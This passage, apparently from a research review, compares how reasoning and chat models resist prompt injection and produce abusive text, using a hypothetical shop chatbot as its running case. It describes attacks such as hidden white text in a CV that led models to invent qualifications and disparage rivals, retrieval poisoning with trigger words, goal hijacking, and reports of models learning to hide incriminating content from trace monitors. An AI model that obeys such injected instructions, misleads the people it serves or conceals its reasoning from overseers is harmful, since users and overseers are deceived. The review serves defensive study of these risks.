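The suffix result is more dramatic, but it comes from a single probe, and the percentages fit only 78 attempts per model, which would be 26 prompts tried three times each. Krishna and colleagues describe the attack as trailing text that changes what an agent is trying to do, but the work they cite for it is about jailbreaks in which a computer searches for a string that makes a model answer a harmful request. They suggest that reasoning models try to make sense of everything in the prompt, while chat models ignore strange text at the end. If so, a reasoning model would be riskier for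 a shop that puts its reviews at the end of the input. However, they did not check this explanation against the reasoning traces. NVIDIA's reasoning model also never fell for the suffix, while Meta's chat model sometimes did, so the explanation can't just be that reasoning makes models take suffixes seriously.

### Direct and indirect injection separately

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested indirect injection, the route open to the kettle reviewer. (They are a different team from the one behind the formula for traces.) They ran 251 injection cases from CyberSecEval 3, a set of security tests, on two matched pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models and on o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

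The first pair was DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The second was Llama 3.3 and R1-70b, a version of Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Zhou and colleagues report only percentages, but these fit 196 direct cases and 55 indirect ones, for a total of 251. The table gives the implied counts.

| Model | Direct injections obeyed (of 196) | Indirect injections obeyed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 31 (15.8%) | 32 (58.2%) |
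| R1-70b | 66 (33.7%) | 32 (58.2%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 (26.5%) | 34 (61.8%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 (34.7%) | 33 (60.0%) |
| o3-mini | 15 (7.7%) | 24 (43.6%) |

One entry differs from the paper, which gives 60.9% for R1 on indirect injection. No whole number of cases out of 55 gives that percentage. The paper's total of 40.23% for R1 implies 101 obeyed injections. Of these, 68 were direct, which leaves 33 indirect ones, or 60% of the 55 cases.

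On indirect injection, where the instruction arrives in external text, R1 and V3 differ by a single case, and R1-70b and Llama 3.3 don't differ at all. All four models followed the injected instruction more than half of the time. A test with only 55 cases could easily miss a real difference of ten points, so these results don't show that reasoning has no effect.

Both reasoning models did worse on direct injection than their non-reasoning counterparts. Zhou and colleagues write that the reasoning models' rates were nearly double those of the others, but this is true only of the distilled model, R1-70b. It obeyed 66 direct injections to Llama's 31, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. R1 obeyed 16 more than V3. If the samples were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve. Because both models faced the same cases, a case-by-case comparison would be a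 better test, but it would require the individual results.

The distilled model shows the larger gap, which suggests that training is the cause. Zhou and colleagues suspect that distillation weakened some of the safety behavior that Meta had trained into Llama 3.3. If so, R1-70b might have done just as badly on direct injection with its thinking switched off. Their experiment can't separate the effect of distillation from the effect of reasoning.

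o3-mini has no chat model to compare with, so its results don't show how much the reasoning contributed. They do show that a model can be quite unwilling to do harm when asked and still be easy to redirect through a document. In a separate test, o3-mini declined to attempt a phishing conversation in 95% of trials, while the other four models almost always went ahead. It also resisted direct injection well, but it obeyed 24 of the 55 indirect injections, only nine fewer than R1.

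Zhou and colleagues also sorted the injections into about 180 that threatened security and 71 that they label "logic". The reasoning models followed a larger share of the security injections (47% and 49%) than of the logic ones (18% and 17%), and they take this as a sign that strong logical reasoning comes with weak security awareness. I don't think the numbers support that, because V3, a chat model, shows the same pattern (44% and 8%). The gap between the reasoning models and their chat counterparts was also wider on the logic injections, where R1 followed 12 to V3's 6 and R1-70b followed 13 to Llama's 2.

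### Traces that are less safe than the answers

The rest of the study by Zhou and colleagues used openly harmful requests, so it concerns the second failure, willingness. It is useful here mainly because it includes a reading of the models' reasoning traces. R1 and R1-70b usually refused when they considered safety in the trace and judged the request unsafe, and complied when they never raised safety or wrongly concluded that the request was fine. The chat models refused immediately, without any written deliberation.

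They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade traces and final answers with the same instructions. Traces were less safe for both models on every set of requests:

| Requests | R1 answers | R1 traces | R1-70b answers | R1-70b traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations of many kinds | 51.6% | 48.5% | 46.0% | 40.4% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 7.4% | 4.8% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| Abuse of a code interpreter | 49.6% | 38.9% | 43.2% | 35.0% |

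(The figures are the share that GPT-4o judged safe. A fourth set, of jailbreaks, showed the same direction.)

Two patterns account for most of the gap. Sometimes the model works out part of a harmful answer, then identifies the problem and refuses. Asked how to break into the United Nations' computer networks, for example, R1 listed some plausible routes in its trace, then stated that this was illegal and declined. In other cases, the model identifies the problem early and looks for a safer version of the task, mentioning some related information along the way. Asked how to get reworded articles past a plagiarism checker, it considered honest paraphrasing, then gave advice on citing sources.

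The first pattern matters more for abusive language, because it could leave an insult in the trace but not in the answer. The second pattern seems mostly harmless, and a grader that marks it unsafe may be penalising the model for discussing a problem it went on to avoid. This kind of grading error probably explains some of the gap between traces and answers.

The reasoning model R1 gave safe answers to more of the policy-violating requests than its chat counterpart V3 did (51.6% against 38.8%), but to far fewer of the code-interpreter requests (49.6% against 82.2%). R1-70b did worse than its chat counterpart, Llama 3.3, on all of these tests. When both models in a pair gave unsafe answers, the reasoning model's answer was generally more detailed and more useful to the person asking. In the simulated phishing conversations, a grader scored R1's social engineering at 2.89 out of 5 and V3's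 at 2.17.

### A hidden instruction in a CV

A model can use the same skill to carry out an injected instruction. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) asked two versions of Qwen 3 30B, a standard chat model and a reasoning model, to recommend one of three fictional candidates for a data science post in Mannheim, Germany. The best candidate, Anika Sharma, had a doctorate in computational linguistics. The worst, Jonas Becker, had a business degree with a mediocre grade and had worked as a supermarket cashier.

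With clean CVs, both models chose Sharma. Wirth then added white text on a white background to Becker's CV, instructing the model to choose him and to portray the others negatively. Both models followed the instructions. The chat model invented qualifications, including experience with the programming language Python, which a recruiter could disprove by opening the CV. The reasoning model planned in its trace to make Becker look good and the others look bad. It then argued that Becker, as a native German speaker, would fit in better in Mannheim, and dismissed Sharma's research as too narrow. These arguments didn't require invented facts, so a recruiter would find the manipulation harder to catch.

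This trace is a clear example of a model accepting an injected instruction. The model noticed the hidden text, treated it as its task, and used its reasoning to carry it out.

In a third experiment, the hidden text listed specific, silly ways to present Becker's weaknesses as strengths, such as praising his grade as a rejection of grade inflation. The chat model used most of them but left out the grade. The reasoning model included the grade, but its letter also described Becker's basic database skills as "reframed as" something grander, which revealed that it was presenting weaknesses as strengths. Wirth calls this meta-cognitive leakage and suggests that the effort of justifying absurd claims caused it.

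That explanation is a guess. Wirth set out to describe kinds of failure, not to measure how often they happen, and says the leaked phrase might not appear in another run. The chat model's omission of the grade might not recur either. The two versions are a good but imperfect match because they are separate releases and their training probably differed, although Wirth claims they differ only in how they produce an answer.

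Still, success rates would miss a difference between the two models in Wirth's study. Both obeyed, so their rates would be equal, but the reasoning model's letter would do more damage. The hidden text asked for disparagement, which is similar to abuse but milder. A reasoning model that accepts a request for insults might similarly tailor them to the customer, using whatever the conversation contains, though Wirth's experiment doesn't test this.

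### Does thinking for longer help?

Comparing a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one always mixes the effect of thinking with the effect of the training that made one of them a reasoning model. Experiments can avoid this by using a single model and varying only how long it thinks. Researchers use the term "inference-time compute" for the computation a model uses to produce a reply, as opposed to the computation used to train it.

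In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. According to VentureBeat, the attacks included manipulated images, false answers to mathematics problems and prompts that overwhelmed the model with information. The researchers let the models think for longer but did not train them against any of the attacks. Attacks generally succeeded less often as thinking time rose, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero, though the researchers acknowledge important exceptions.

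Six months later, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 smaller open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They said the OpenAI paper was vague about how it lengthened the thinking, so they used budget forcing, which anyone can reproduce. The experimenter sets a number of tokens for the reasoning trace. If the model reaches the limit, the software ends the trace and prompts for the final answer. If the model would end its trace early, the software adds the word "Wait" so the model continues. Budgets ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

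Their injection test is similar to the pineapple example. Each item has a main instruction and some data to apply it to, and the data contains an unrelated instruction that the model should ignore. Longer thinking generally helped. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, ignored the unrelated instruction about 35% of the time with a budget of 100 tokens and about 75% of the time with a budget of 16,000.

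Two details of the set-up make this result less reassuring for the shop. First, the prompt included an explicit rule against following any instructions in the data. Wu and colleagues think this is the main reason for the gain, because a longer trace gives the model more chance to recall the rule and apply it. A developer whose prompt lacks such a rule might see less benefit. Second, a reasoning model forced to stop after 100 tokens is not equivalent to a chat model, so part of the improvement may come from relaxing that limit. Even after the improvement, QwQ-32B still obeyed about one in four unrelated instructions.

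Wu and colleagues also tested openly harmful requests, using a benchmark with 45 categories that include personal insults. Extra thinking made almost no difference. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% of the requests at every thinking budget. Zaremba and colleagues had also found little benefit on such requests. Wu and colleagues suggest that more thinking doesn't lead to a clearer decision because harmful requests are often ambiguous.

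Taken together, these results suggest that longer thinking acts on the first failure and mostly leaves the second alone. In the invented example from the previous section, 30% of traces accepted the review's request for insults, 60% of those led to a toxic reply, and the overall rate was 18.7%. Suppose that longer thinking cut the share of accepting traces to 10% and changed nothing else. The rate would become

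0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.069, or 6.9%.

That would be a worthwhile drop. But the result on harmful requests is an average over 45 categories, and the result for insults alone could be different.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra thinking helps more when the pieces of an attack resemble things the model saw in training. A model that already resists an attack fairly well would then gain a lot from thinking about it, while a model with no relevant training would gain little. The experiments fit this hypothesis. Extra compute added more robustness when the starting model was more robust, and model size didn't explain the pattern. The abstract also notes that the benefit Zaremba and colleagues found fades when the attacker can use the model's internal gradients to design the attack, or can attack through images. For the kettle shop, the hypothesis implies that longer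 thinking would help most with a chatbot that already ignores most instructions in reviews, and least with one that usually follows them.

### What changes when people can see the trace

Zaremba and colleagues had assumed that nobody outside the company could read the reasoning traces. Wu and colleagues dropped that assumption and scored the traces instead of the final answers. Under this scoring, robustness to injection fell as the token budget grew, reversing the earlier trend. R1-Qwen-14B, a distilled model, went from about 90% robust with a budget of 100 tokens to less than 20% with 16,000.

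Their argument for why this should happen is short. Let M be the set of tokens that would count as a failure, such as a secret key or an abusive word, and let E_L be the event that at least one of them appears in the first L tokens of the trace. Any trace with such a token in its first L tokens also has one in its first L + 1, so

Pr[E_L] ≤ Pr[E_{L+1}].

A longer trace can therefore never be safer by this measure. If every token carries at least some small risk p, whatever came before it, then

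Pr[E_L] ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L.

If each token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad token is about 1% after 100 tokens and about 80% after 16,000. Toxicity scores rise for the same reason when researchers draw 25 continuations instead of one.

The two findings don't conflict, because they come from the same kinds of models on the same tests, with one scoring the reasoning trace and the other the final answer. Over a long trace, a model has more opportunities to write something harmful and also more opportunities to catch it before answering. Showing the trace to users means that harmful text in it can reach them, but it doesn't make the model weaker.

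Wu and colleagues warn against reading too much into the falling scores. They point out that in most injection attacks the attacker wants to control the final output, so it does no harm for the model to consider the injected instruction in its trace and then drop it. Visible traces are a bigger problem for secrets, which leak as soon as they appear anywhere, and for dangerous instructions, which a reader can copy from the trace.

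I think abuse in a reasoning trace should be treated like a leaked secret, even when an injection caused it, because customers can read the insults if the trace is displayed. A shop that displays traces should therefore count abusive ones as failures, and longer thinking could make things worse for it. A shop that hides traces can judge the model by its final answers, where longer thinking helped or at least did no harm.

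Hiding the trace doesn't remove every risk, because some reasoning models can use tools while they are still thinking. If an injection gets a model to send an email partway through its trace, the email can't be recalled even if the model rejects the instruction later in the trace. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could make such calls inside their reasoning. For Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, robustness fell from 100% with a budget of 100 tokens to about 87% with 8,000. The models had no built-in tools, so this is only a first indication. The equivalent risk for abusive language would be a chatbot that posts a public reply to a review before it has finished thinking.

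Hidden traces can also leak. In a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Such leaks matter when the trace contains secrets, but much less when it contains abusive text, because a user who works that hard to see the trace is unlikely to be an unsuspecting customer.

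### Results from 2026

Some newer models let the developer choose how much thinking they do, so the same model can be tested at different settings. This makes for a better matched comparison than any of those from 2025. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a web summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, includes such a comparison. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. The models were operating a computer on a user's behalf, and the figures are success rates for a single attack.

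| Model | Extended thinking | Standard mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 14.4% |

Thinking seems to have helped Sonnet 4.6 a little and made no real difference to Mythos Preview. The summary gives Mythos Preview's single-attempt rate on another benchmark as 0.1% in one place and 0.6% in another, so a difference of 0.04 points is not worth interpreting. But the gap between the two models is roughly thirtyfold, so even with a generous allowance for errors, the choice of model appears to matter far more than whether thinking is enabled.

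Injection success also depends heavily on the task. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that injections failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. This difference can't be attributed to extended thinking, because the environment also changed.

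By the 200th attempt, the success rate in the graphical interface reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly succeed. The observed 78.6% is lower, which suggests that some scenarios are easy to attack while others resist nearly every attempt. If so, a patient attacker would do better to look for a weak application than to keep attacking a strong one.

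OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports much better figures. In OpenAI's automated tests of indirect injection, robustness rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from about 38 in 1,000 to about 2. Robustness to direct injection reached 99.99%. OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

Gray Swan's external test in the same card was harder. It used 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests and allowed 15 attempts per scenario. At least one attempt succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The 8.5% figure is probably so much higher than 0.21% because people had already picked these attacks as effective and the attacker needed only one success in 15 attempts. The attackers' goals were data theft, destruction of data, taking over systems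 and unauthorised payments. Getting a model to end a summary with an insult is a different kind of goal, and a model might well treat that request as less alarming than a request to transfer money.

Anthropic's models improved over the same months. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, the company wrote that injection robustness had improved more over Opus 4.8 than any other area of agentic safety.

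Newer reasoning models resist injection far better than R1 did. Judging by their system cards, the improvement seems to come mostly from training aimed at injection rather than from reasoning itself. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's results to training against an automated attacker, and thinking mode made hardly any difference for Mythos Preview. However, training aimed at injection could also teach a model to use its thinking better, as *Get RICH or Die Scaling* would predict.

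In independent tests, the security company Reco attacked Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them nearly identical safety scores, but the models responded differently. Opus 4.8 usually pointed out the injected instruction, explained what was suspicious about it and declined to follow it. Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 52% of the injection tests. Outside observers can't tell whether an empty reply came from the model's reasoning or from a safeguard around the model. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, and Fable adds strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If such a safeguard produced the empty replies, they are not evidence that the model itself recognised the attack. Empty replies also make the system less useful, because a customer who asks about a kettle avoids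 the injected insult but doesn't get the summary either.

Reading the traces won't necessarily resolve such questions. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its own thinking. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its trace. These findings come from tests of concealment, not injection, and OpenAI notes that its evidence comes largely from cases where it told the model to evade monitoring. Even so, researchers who count how often these models' traces accept an injected request now have less reason to assume that a model ignored the request if its trace never mentions it.

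## Experiments that measured toxic output

Most injection experiments measure whether a model obeyed the injected instruction, whatever it was. If the kettle chatbot accepts an instruction in a review to write insults, whether it then writes them depends on how readily it produces abuse. The best measurements of that come from experiments without injection. In June 2026, Kini and colleagues published an audit of small open models in which they scored the replies of reasoning models and ordinary chat models for toxicity.

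### The June 2026 audit

The audit covered five chat models (four from the Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family) and ten reasoning models, all with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Developers trained three of the reasoning models by fine-tuning on reasoning traces, three by reinforcement learning, and four by distillation from DeepSeek-R1.

Each model had to continue about 1,200 sentence openings, writing roughly 150 words for each. The openings came from the toxic part of *RealToxicityPrompts*, so many were already abusive. Kini and colleagues repeated the test with three kinds of system prompt. Three neutral prompts only described a helpful assistant. Five forbidding prompts banned toxic content, some of them even if the user asked for it. Six encouraging prompts instructed the model to produce it, either openly or through a pretext such as role-play.

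| Models | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Forbidding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat models | 17.7% | 34.2% | 13.5% |
| Fine-tuned on traces | 41.9% | 49.2% | 40.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 31.4% | 44.9% | 20.9% |
| Distilled | 20.3% | 45.1% | 13.8% |

These figures are expected toxicity (average scores), so 17.7% doesn't mean that 17.7% of the replies were toxic. The "encouraging" column averages the results for individual models.

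Under the neutral prompt, the fine-tuned models scored more than twice as high as the chat models, while the distilled models scored only slightly higher. The prompt that forbids toxic content is the closest to the kettle shop's normal situation, since the shop's system prompt asks for a friendly tone. Forbidding toxic content lowered the average score by about a quarter for the chat models and about a third for the distilled and reinforcement-learning models, but barely changed it for the fine-tuned models.

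Kini and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on traces weakened the system prompt's control over the model's tone. That may be right, but another of their tests suggests a simpler explanation for at least one model. When asked to label short descriptions of behaviour as "wrong" or "not wrong", the smallest fine-tuned model was recorded as refusing 100% of these harmless questions. When the prompt included five worked examples, it refused none. Five examples probably wouldn't have eliminated every refusal if the model had been avoiding the subject. More likely, the scoring counted answers that weren't in the expected form as refusals.

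A model with that problem might also have repeated the abusive opening before continuing it, or commented on it at length. Perspective would then have scored the quoted abuse along with anything the model added. This explanation may apply only to the smallest fine-tuned model, because the two larger ones still refused most of the moral questions even when given examples. Reading a sample of the replies would settle whether this happened.

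### Comparing each model with its own counterpart

The averages above compare each group of reasoning models with all five chat models, but the groups have different counterparts among those chat models. The fine-tuned group includes versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, which had the highest toxicity scores of the chat models before any reasoning training. The reinforcement-learning group has only smaller models, whose counterparts scored much lower. Subtracting the score of each model's own counterpart gives a different result.

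| Training method | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Forbidding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on traces | +18.0 | +1.6 | +22.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | +21.7 | +22.3 | +14.1 |
| Distilled | +0.3 | +7.5 | −1.8 |

(Average change in expected toxicity, in percentage points.)

Kini and colleagues say that fine-tuning increased toxic output the most under every kind of prompt, but the matched comparison supports this only for the forbidding prompt. Reinforcement learning increased it slightly more than fine-tuning did under the neutral prompt and far more under the encouraging one, where fine-tuning made almost no difference on average.

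The reinforcement-learning result has its own problem, because the counterparts are not always the models that the developers started from. The developers of DeepScaleR, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in that group, applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, but Kini and colleagues compare DeepScaleR with the ordinary Qwen chat model. DeepScaleR scored 23.6% under the neutral prompt, 36.2% under the encouraging one and 18.5% under the forbidding one. The distilled model scored 23.3%, 36.4% and 18.0%. Nearly all of the toxicity that DeepScaleR shows beyond the Qwen model's therefore seems to have been there before reinforcement learning.

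Kini and colleagues also tested DeepCoder, a similar model trained on programming problems instead of mathematics. It scored almost the same as DeepScaleR, and they took this as evidence that reinforcement learning itself was responsible, regardless of the training subject. But both models were trained from the same distilled model, which explains the similar scores at least as well.

The remaining evidence against reinforcement learning comes from two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Their toxicity under the neutral prompt was about 35%, compared with 8.6% for their chat counterpart. One of them, the original Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode on, is older than the chat model, so other changes between releases could explain some of the difference.

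Distillation increased toxic output in some models and reduced it in others, so the average showed little harm. Under the neutral prompt, toxic output rose by more than 11 points in both the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the Llama model, but fell by 17 points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 5 in the 14-billion-parameter one. DeepSeek had built the two smaller Qwen versions from models specialised in mathematics rather than the chat models they were compared with, which may partly explain why they moved in opposite directions.

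### If the model has accepted the request

The encouraging prompt most closely resembles a successful injection. Ye and colleagues found that a model can mistake a command in external text for a command from somebody with authority. A model that made this mistake with a hostile review would be in roughly the same position as a model whose developer had asked it to be abusive. The next table shows the share of replies to the encouraging prompts that scored 0.5 or more.

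| Chat model | Toxic replies | Reasoning counterpart | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | Distilled | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 19.3% | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 28.6% |
| | | Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.1% | Fine-tuned | 45.1% |
| | | DeepScaleR | 36.3% |
| | | Distilled | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9% | Fine-tuned | 51.4% |
| | | Distilled | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.2% | Fine-tuned | 67.3% |
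| | | Distilled | 52.3% |

The chat models responded very differently to a system prompt that demanded abuse. Llama-3.1-8B almost always stayed civil, and its average toxicity score was the same as under the neutral prompt. The two larger Qwen2.5 models produced toxic text about two thirds of the time. This left little room for their reasoning versions to be more toxic, and three of the four were less so. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored much lower than the larger Qwen2.5 models, perhaps because very small models are worse at following any elaborate instruction.

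The Llama pair shows how much the second failure can matter. Suppose that both versions ran the kettle chatbot and both accepted 30% of reviews asking for insults (an invented figure). Using the table for what happens next, the chat model would produce abuse in

0.30 × 0.038 = 0.011, or about 1% of cases,

and the distilled model in

0.30 × 0.542 = 0.163, or about 16%.

To get back to 1%, the distilled model would have to cut the share of requests it accepts from 30% to about 2%.

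DeepSeek made the distilled Llama model from Meta's base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been through the training that teaches the chat version to refuse. The Llama result therefore doesn't show that reasoning training removed a model's ability to refuse. DeepSeek's training evidently didn't teach the distilled model to refuse either. A company choosing between the two models would face the same risk whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. Because the base model had no refusal training to preserve, the developer has to add safety training after distillation.

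The two reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B also make it hard to attribute toxic output to reasoning itself. Both are the same size, come from the same company and write out their thinking, but one produced toxic text in 28.6% of replies and the other in 80.2%.

The encouraging prompt probably overstates the danger of an injection. The request for abuse was in the system prompt, which has the highest authority, and the user also supplied an abusive sentence and asked for more. A customer asking about a kettle wouldn't supply abusive text, and the input would still include the shop's real system prompt, with its instruction to be friendly. However, Kini and colleagues used six fixed wordings, while an attacker could keep revising a review until it worked.

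### Drift, and why it doesn't prove the cause

Kini and colleagues suggest that reasoning training makes models more toxic because it moves their behaviour in general a long way from the chat model's. They measure this movement, which they call behavioural drift, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(y | x) is the probability that the reasoning model gives reply y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) is the same probability for the chat model, then

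D_KL(P ‖ Q) = average of log [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)],

taken over replies that the reasoning model writes. In practice, they sampled replies from the reasoning model, had both models compute how likely each reply was, and averaged the log of the ratio. A reply that is ten times as likely under the reasoning model contributes about 2.3 (the natural log of 10). If the two models behave identically, the divergence is zero.

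They calculated this only for 1.5-billion-parameter models. The table pairs their drift figures with the expected toxicity of the same models.

| Model | Drift, neutral | Toxicity, neutral | Drift, encouraging | Toxicity, encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 345.7 | 23.6% | 345.1 | 36.2% |
| Distilled | 357.4 | 23.3% | 352.3 | 36.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 474.2 | 40.4% | 473.7 | 43.3% |

Turning the Qwen base model into the chat model produced a drift of only 23.4 under the neutral prompt, so by this measure, reasoning training changed the model's output much more than ordinary chat training did. Kini and colleagues point out that the fine-tuned model drifted furthest and was also the most toxic.

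The pattern is based on only three models, one of which was fine-tuned from another. With so few models, almost any property that distinguishes the fine-tuned model from the other two would correlate with toxicity equally well.

Length also inflates the measure, as Kini and colleagues acknowledge. The log ratio for a whole reply is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. If each token contributes 0.1 on average, a reply of 100 tokens has a divergence of 10, and a trace and reply totaling 3,500 tokens have a divergence of 350.

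KL divergence also doesn't distinguish between a model becoming more toxic and becoming less toxic. A model that became much more polite would also drift. The distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose toxicity fell by half under the neutral prompt, would have been a useful test, but the drift figures don't include models of that size. Drift also doesn't track the prompt's effect on toxicity. DeepScaleR's toxicity rose by half from the neutral prompt to the encouraging one, while its drift stayed practically the same.

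Kini and colleagues call the drift measure only diagnostic. They recommend that developers report drift as a warning sign and add penalties to reasoning training to protect refusals and civility. Training several copies of one model on the same traces, each with a different penalty for drifting, would be a fairer test of whether drift causes toxicity. If toxicity fell steadily as the penalty rose, while the traces stayed about the same length, drift would look much more like a cause.

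### Tests in which reasoning models did no worse

Zhou and colleagues found that R1-70b, a larger distilled model, was 11 points safer on hate and toxicity than its chat counterpart, Llama 3.3, when both were given 5,694 openly harmful requests. R1-70b was less safe overall, and it trailed by more than 20 points on security risks and some other categories.

This contradicts the audit less directly than it seems to. DeepSeek built R1-70b from Meta's finished chat model, so R1-70b could have kept some of that model's training against abuse. The 8-billion-parameter version never had that training. The tests also differ, because Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a response gave any help with a harmful request, while Kini and colleagues scored the language of a continuation. A model that declined to help but quoted toxic language could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

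The full-size R1 also shows no sign of being especially prone to abusive output. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, to R1 and its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They used the classifier Llama Guard to flag harmful responses. The counts below are consistent with the percentages they report.

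| Category | Requests | R1 flagged | V3 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 28 | 13 (46.4%) | 1 (3.6%) |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 17 (42.5%) | 14 (35.0%) |
| Misinformation | 34 | 20 (58.8%) | 17 (50.0%) |
| Other illegal activity | 58 | 7 (12.1%) | 2 (3.4%) |
| General harm | 21 | 2 (9.5%) | 1 (4.8%) |
| Harassment | 19 | 1 (5.3%) | 1 (5.3%) |
| All | 200 | 60 (30.0%) | 36 (18.0%) |

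R1 was clearly less safe overall, but half of its 24 extra failures involved weapons and drugs. The two models tied on harassment, which was R1's best category. In one example from Marjanović and colleagues, R1 recognised a request to encourage bullying as harmful, refused it, and wrote about respect and seeking support instead.

Nineteen requests are too few to establish that reasoning left harassment unchanged. A model with a 15% failure rate would have about a one in five chance of failing no more than once in 19 tries. The result does rule out anything like the increase on weapons and drugs, where failures rose from one to 13. One possible reason for the difference is that a reasoning model's reasoning may focus on solving a chemistry question, while an insult requires little problem-solving.

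The audit's results also differed by test. On a separate set of dangerous requests, the chat models' safety score was 80% and the distilled models' was 20%. Yet under the neutral prompt, the distilled models' expected toxicity was almost the same as that of their own counterparts (20.3% and 20.0%). The distilled models would therefore have looked very unsafe to a developer who tested only refusals of dangerous requests, but fine to one who tested only toxicity.

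Two measures of abuse can rank the same pair of models differently. Kini and colleagues also asked models whether they agreed with stereotypes about groups, and had another language model judge the replies. When the system prompt told the model to hate a particular group, the Llama chat model gave stereotyped replies 79% of the time and its distilled version 22%. Under the encouraging prompts in the toxicity test, the chat model's average score was 8.1% and the distilled version's was 50.1%. A model can agree with a stereotype politely, and Perspective is poor at detecting polite hatred. An attacker might therefore get a shop's chatbot to demean a group of customers without it using any rude words.

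### Injections that asked for abuse

Researchers have used prompt injection to try to elicit abusive text since the first academic work on the subject. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) attacked applications built on GPT-3 with simple handwritten inputs. In one kind of attack, which they called goal hijacking, they instructed the model to abandon its task and print a sentence they had chosen, sometimes a hateful one. They found that an attacker with little skill could easily misdirect the model.

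This was direct injection. The attacker had already written the hateful sentence, and the model only had to copy it. That is a fair test of whether hateful text can appear in a model's output, but it gives little idea of what a model would write by itself, including whether it would insult a person. GPT-3 also came before reasoning models and had far less safety training than current chat models.

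*Vocabulary Attack to Hijack Large Language Model Applications* (2024) reused one of these offensive sentences as a target output for two open models, FLAN-T5-XXL and Llama2-7B-chat, and added a harmless boast as a second target, much like the pineapples in the kettle example. If a model prints the boast but not the offensive sentence, it probably refused because of the content, not because it resisted the hijacking. The experimenters first checked whether each model would comply with a plain request, without the extra words designed to help the attack, because a model that complies anyway doesn't show that those words work.

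*Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the attacker plants a single document in the collection that a chatbot searches. Some of the document's text makes the search system retrieve it only when the user's question includes a chosen word, such as a brand name. Other text weakens the model's safety training, and the rest is the attacker's command. The chatbot behaves normally when the question doesn't include the chosen word, so the developer could easily miss the attack in testing.

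The attack goals in this study included insults and threats against the user, biased opinions, refusals to answer and leaks of private text. Chaudhari and colleagues considered abuse harder to produce than some of the others, because the attacker has to draw the model away from the user's question and then get past its safety training. A hostile kettle review would have to do both as well.

The researchers developed the attack on open models from the Gemma, Vicuna and Llama families, using access to the models' internals to find effective text, and showed that it could carry over to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They also attacked Chat with RTX, a commercial NVIDIA program that answers questions about a user's files, without knowing how it was built. From that attack, they highlight biased opinions and leaked passages rather than abuse. None of the models in the study was a reasoning model, and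 few people who post reviews could run the optimisation the attack needs.

*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) includes a case study in which an attacker added a request for offensive output to a user's harmless message. Disguising the request made it succeed more often on small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, none of which are reasoning models.

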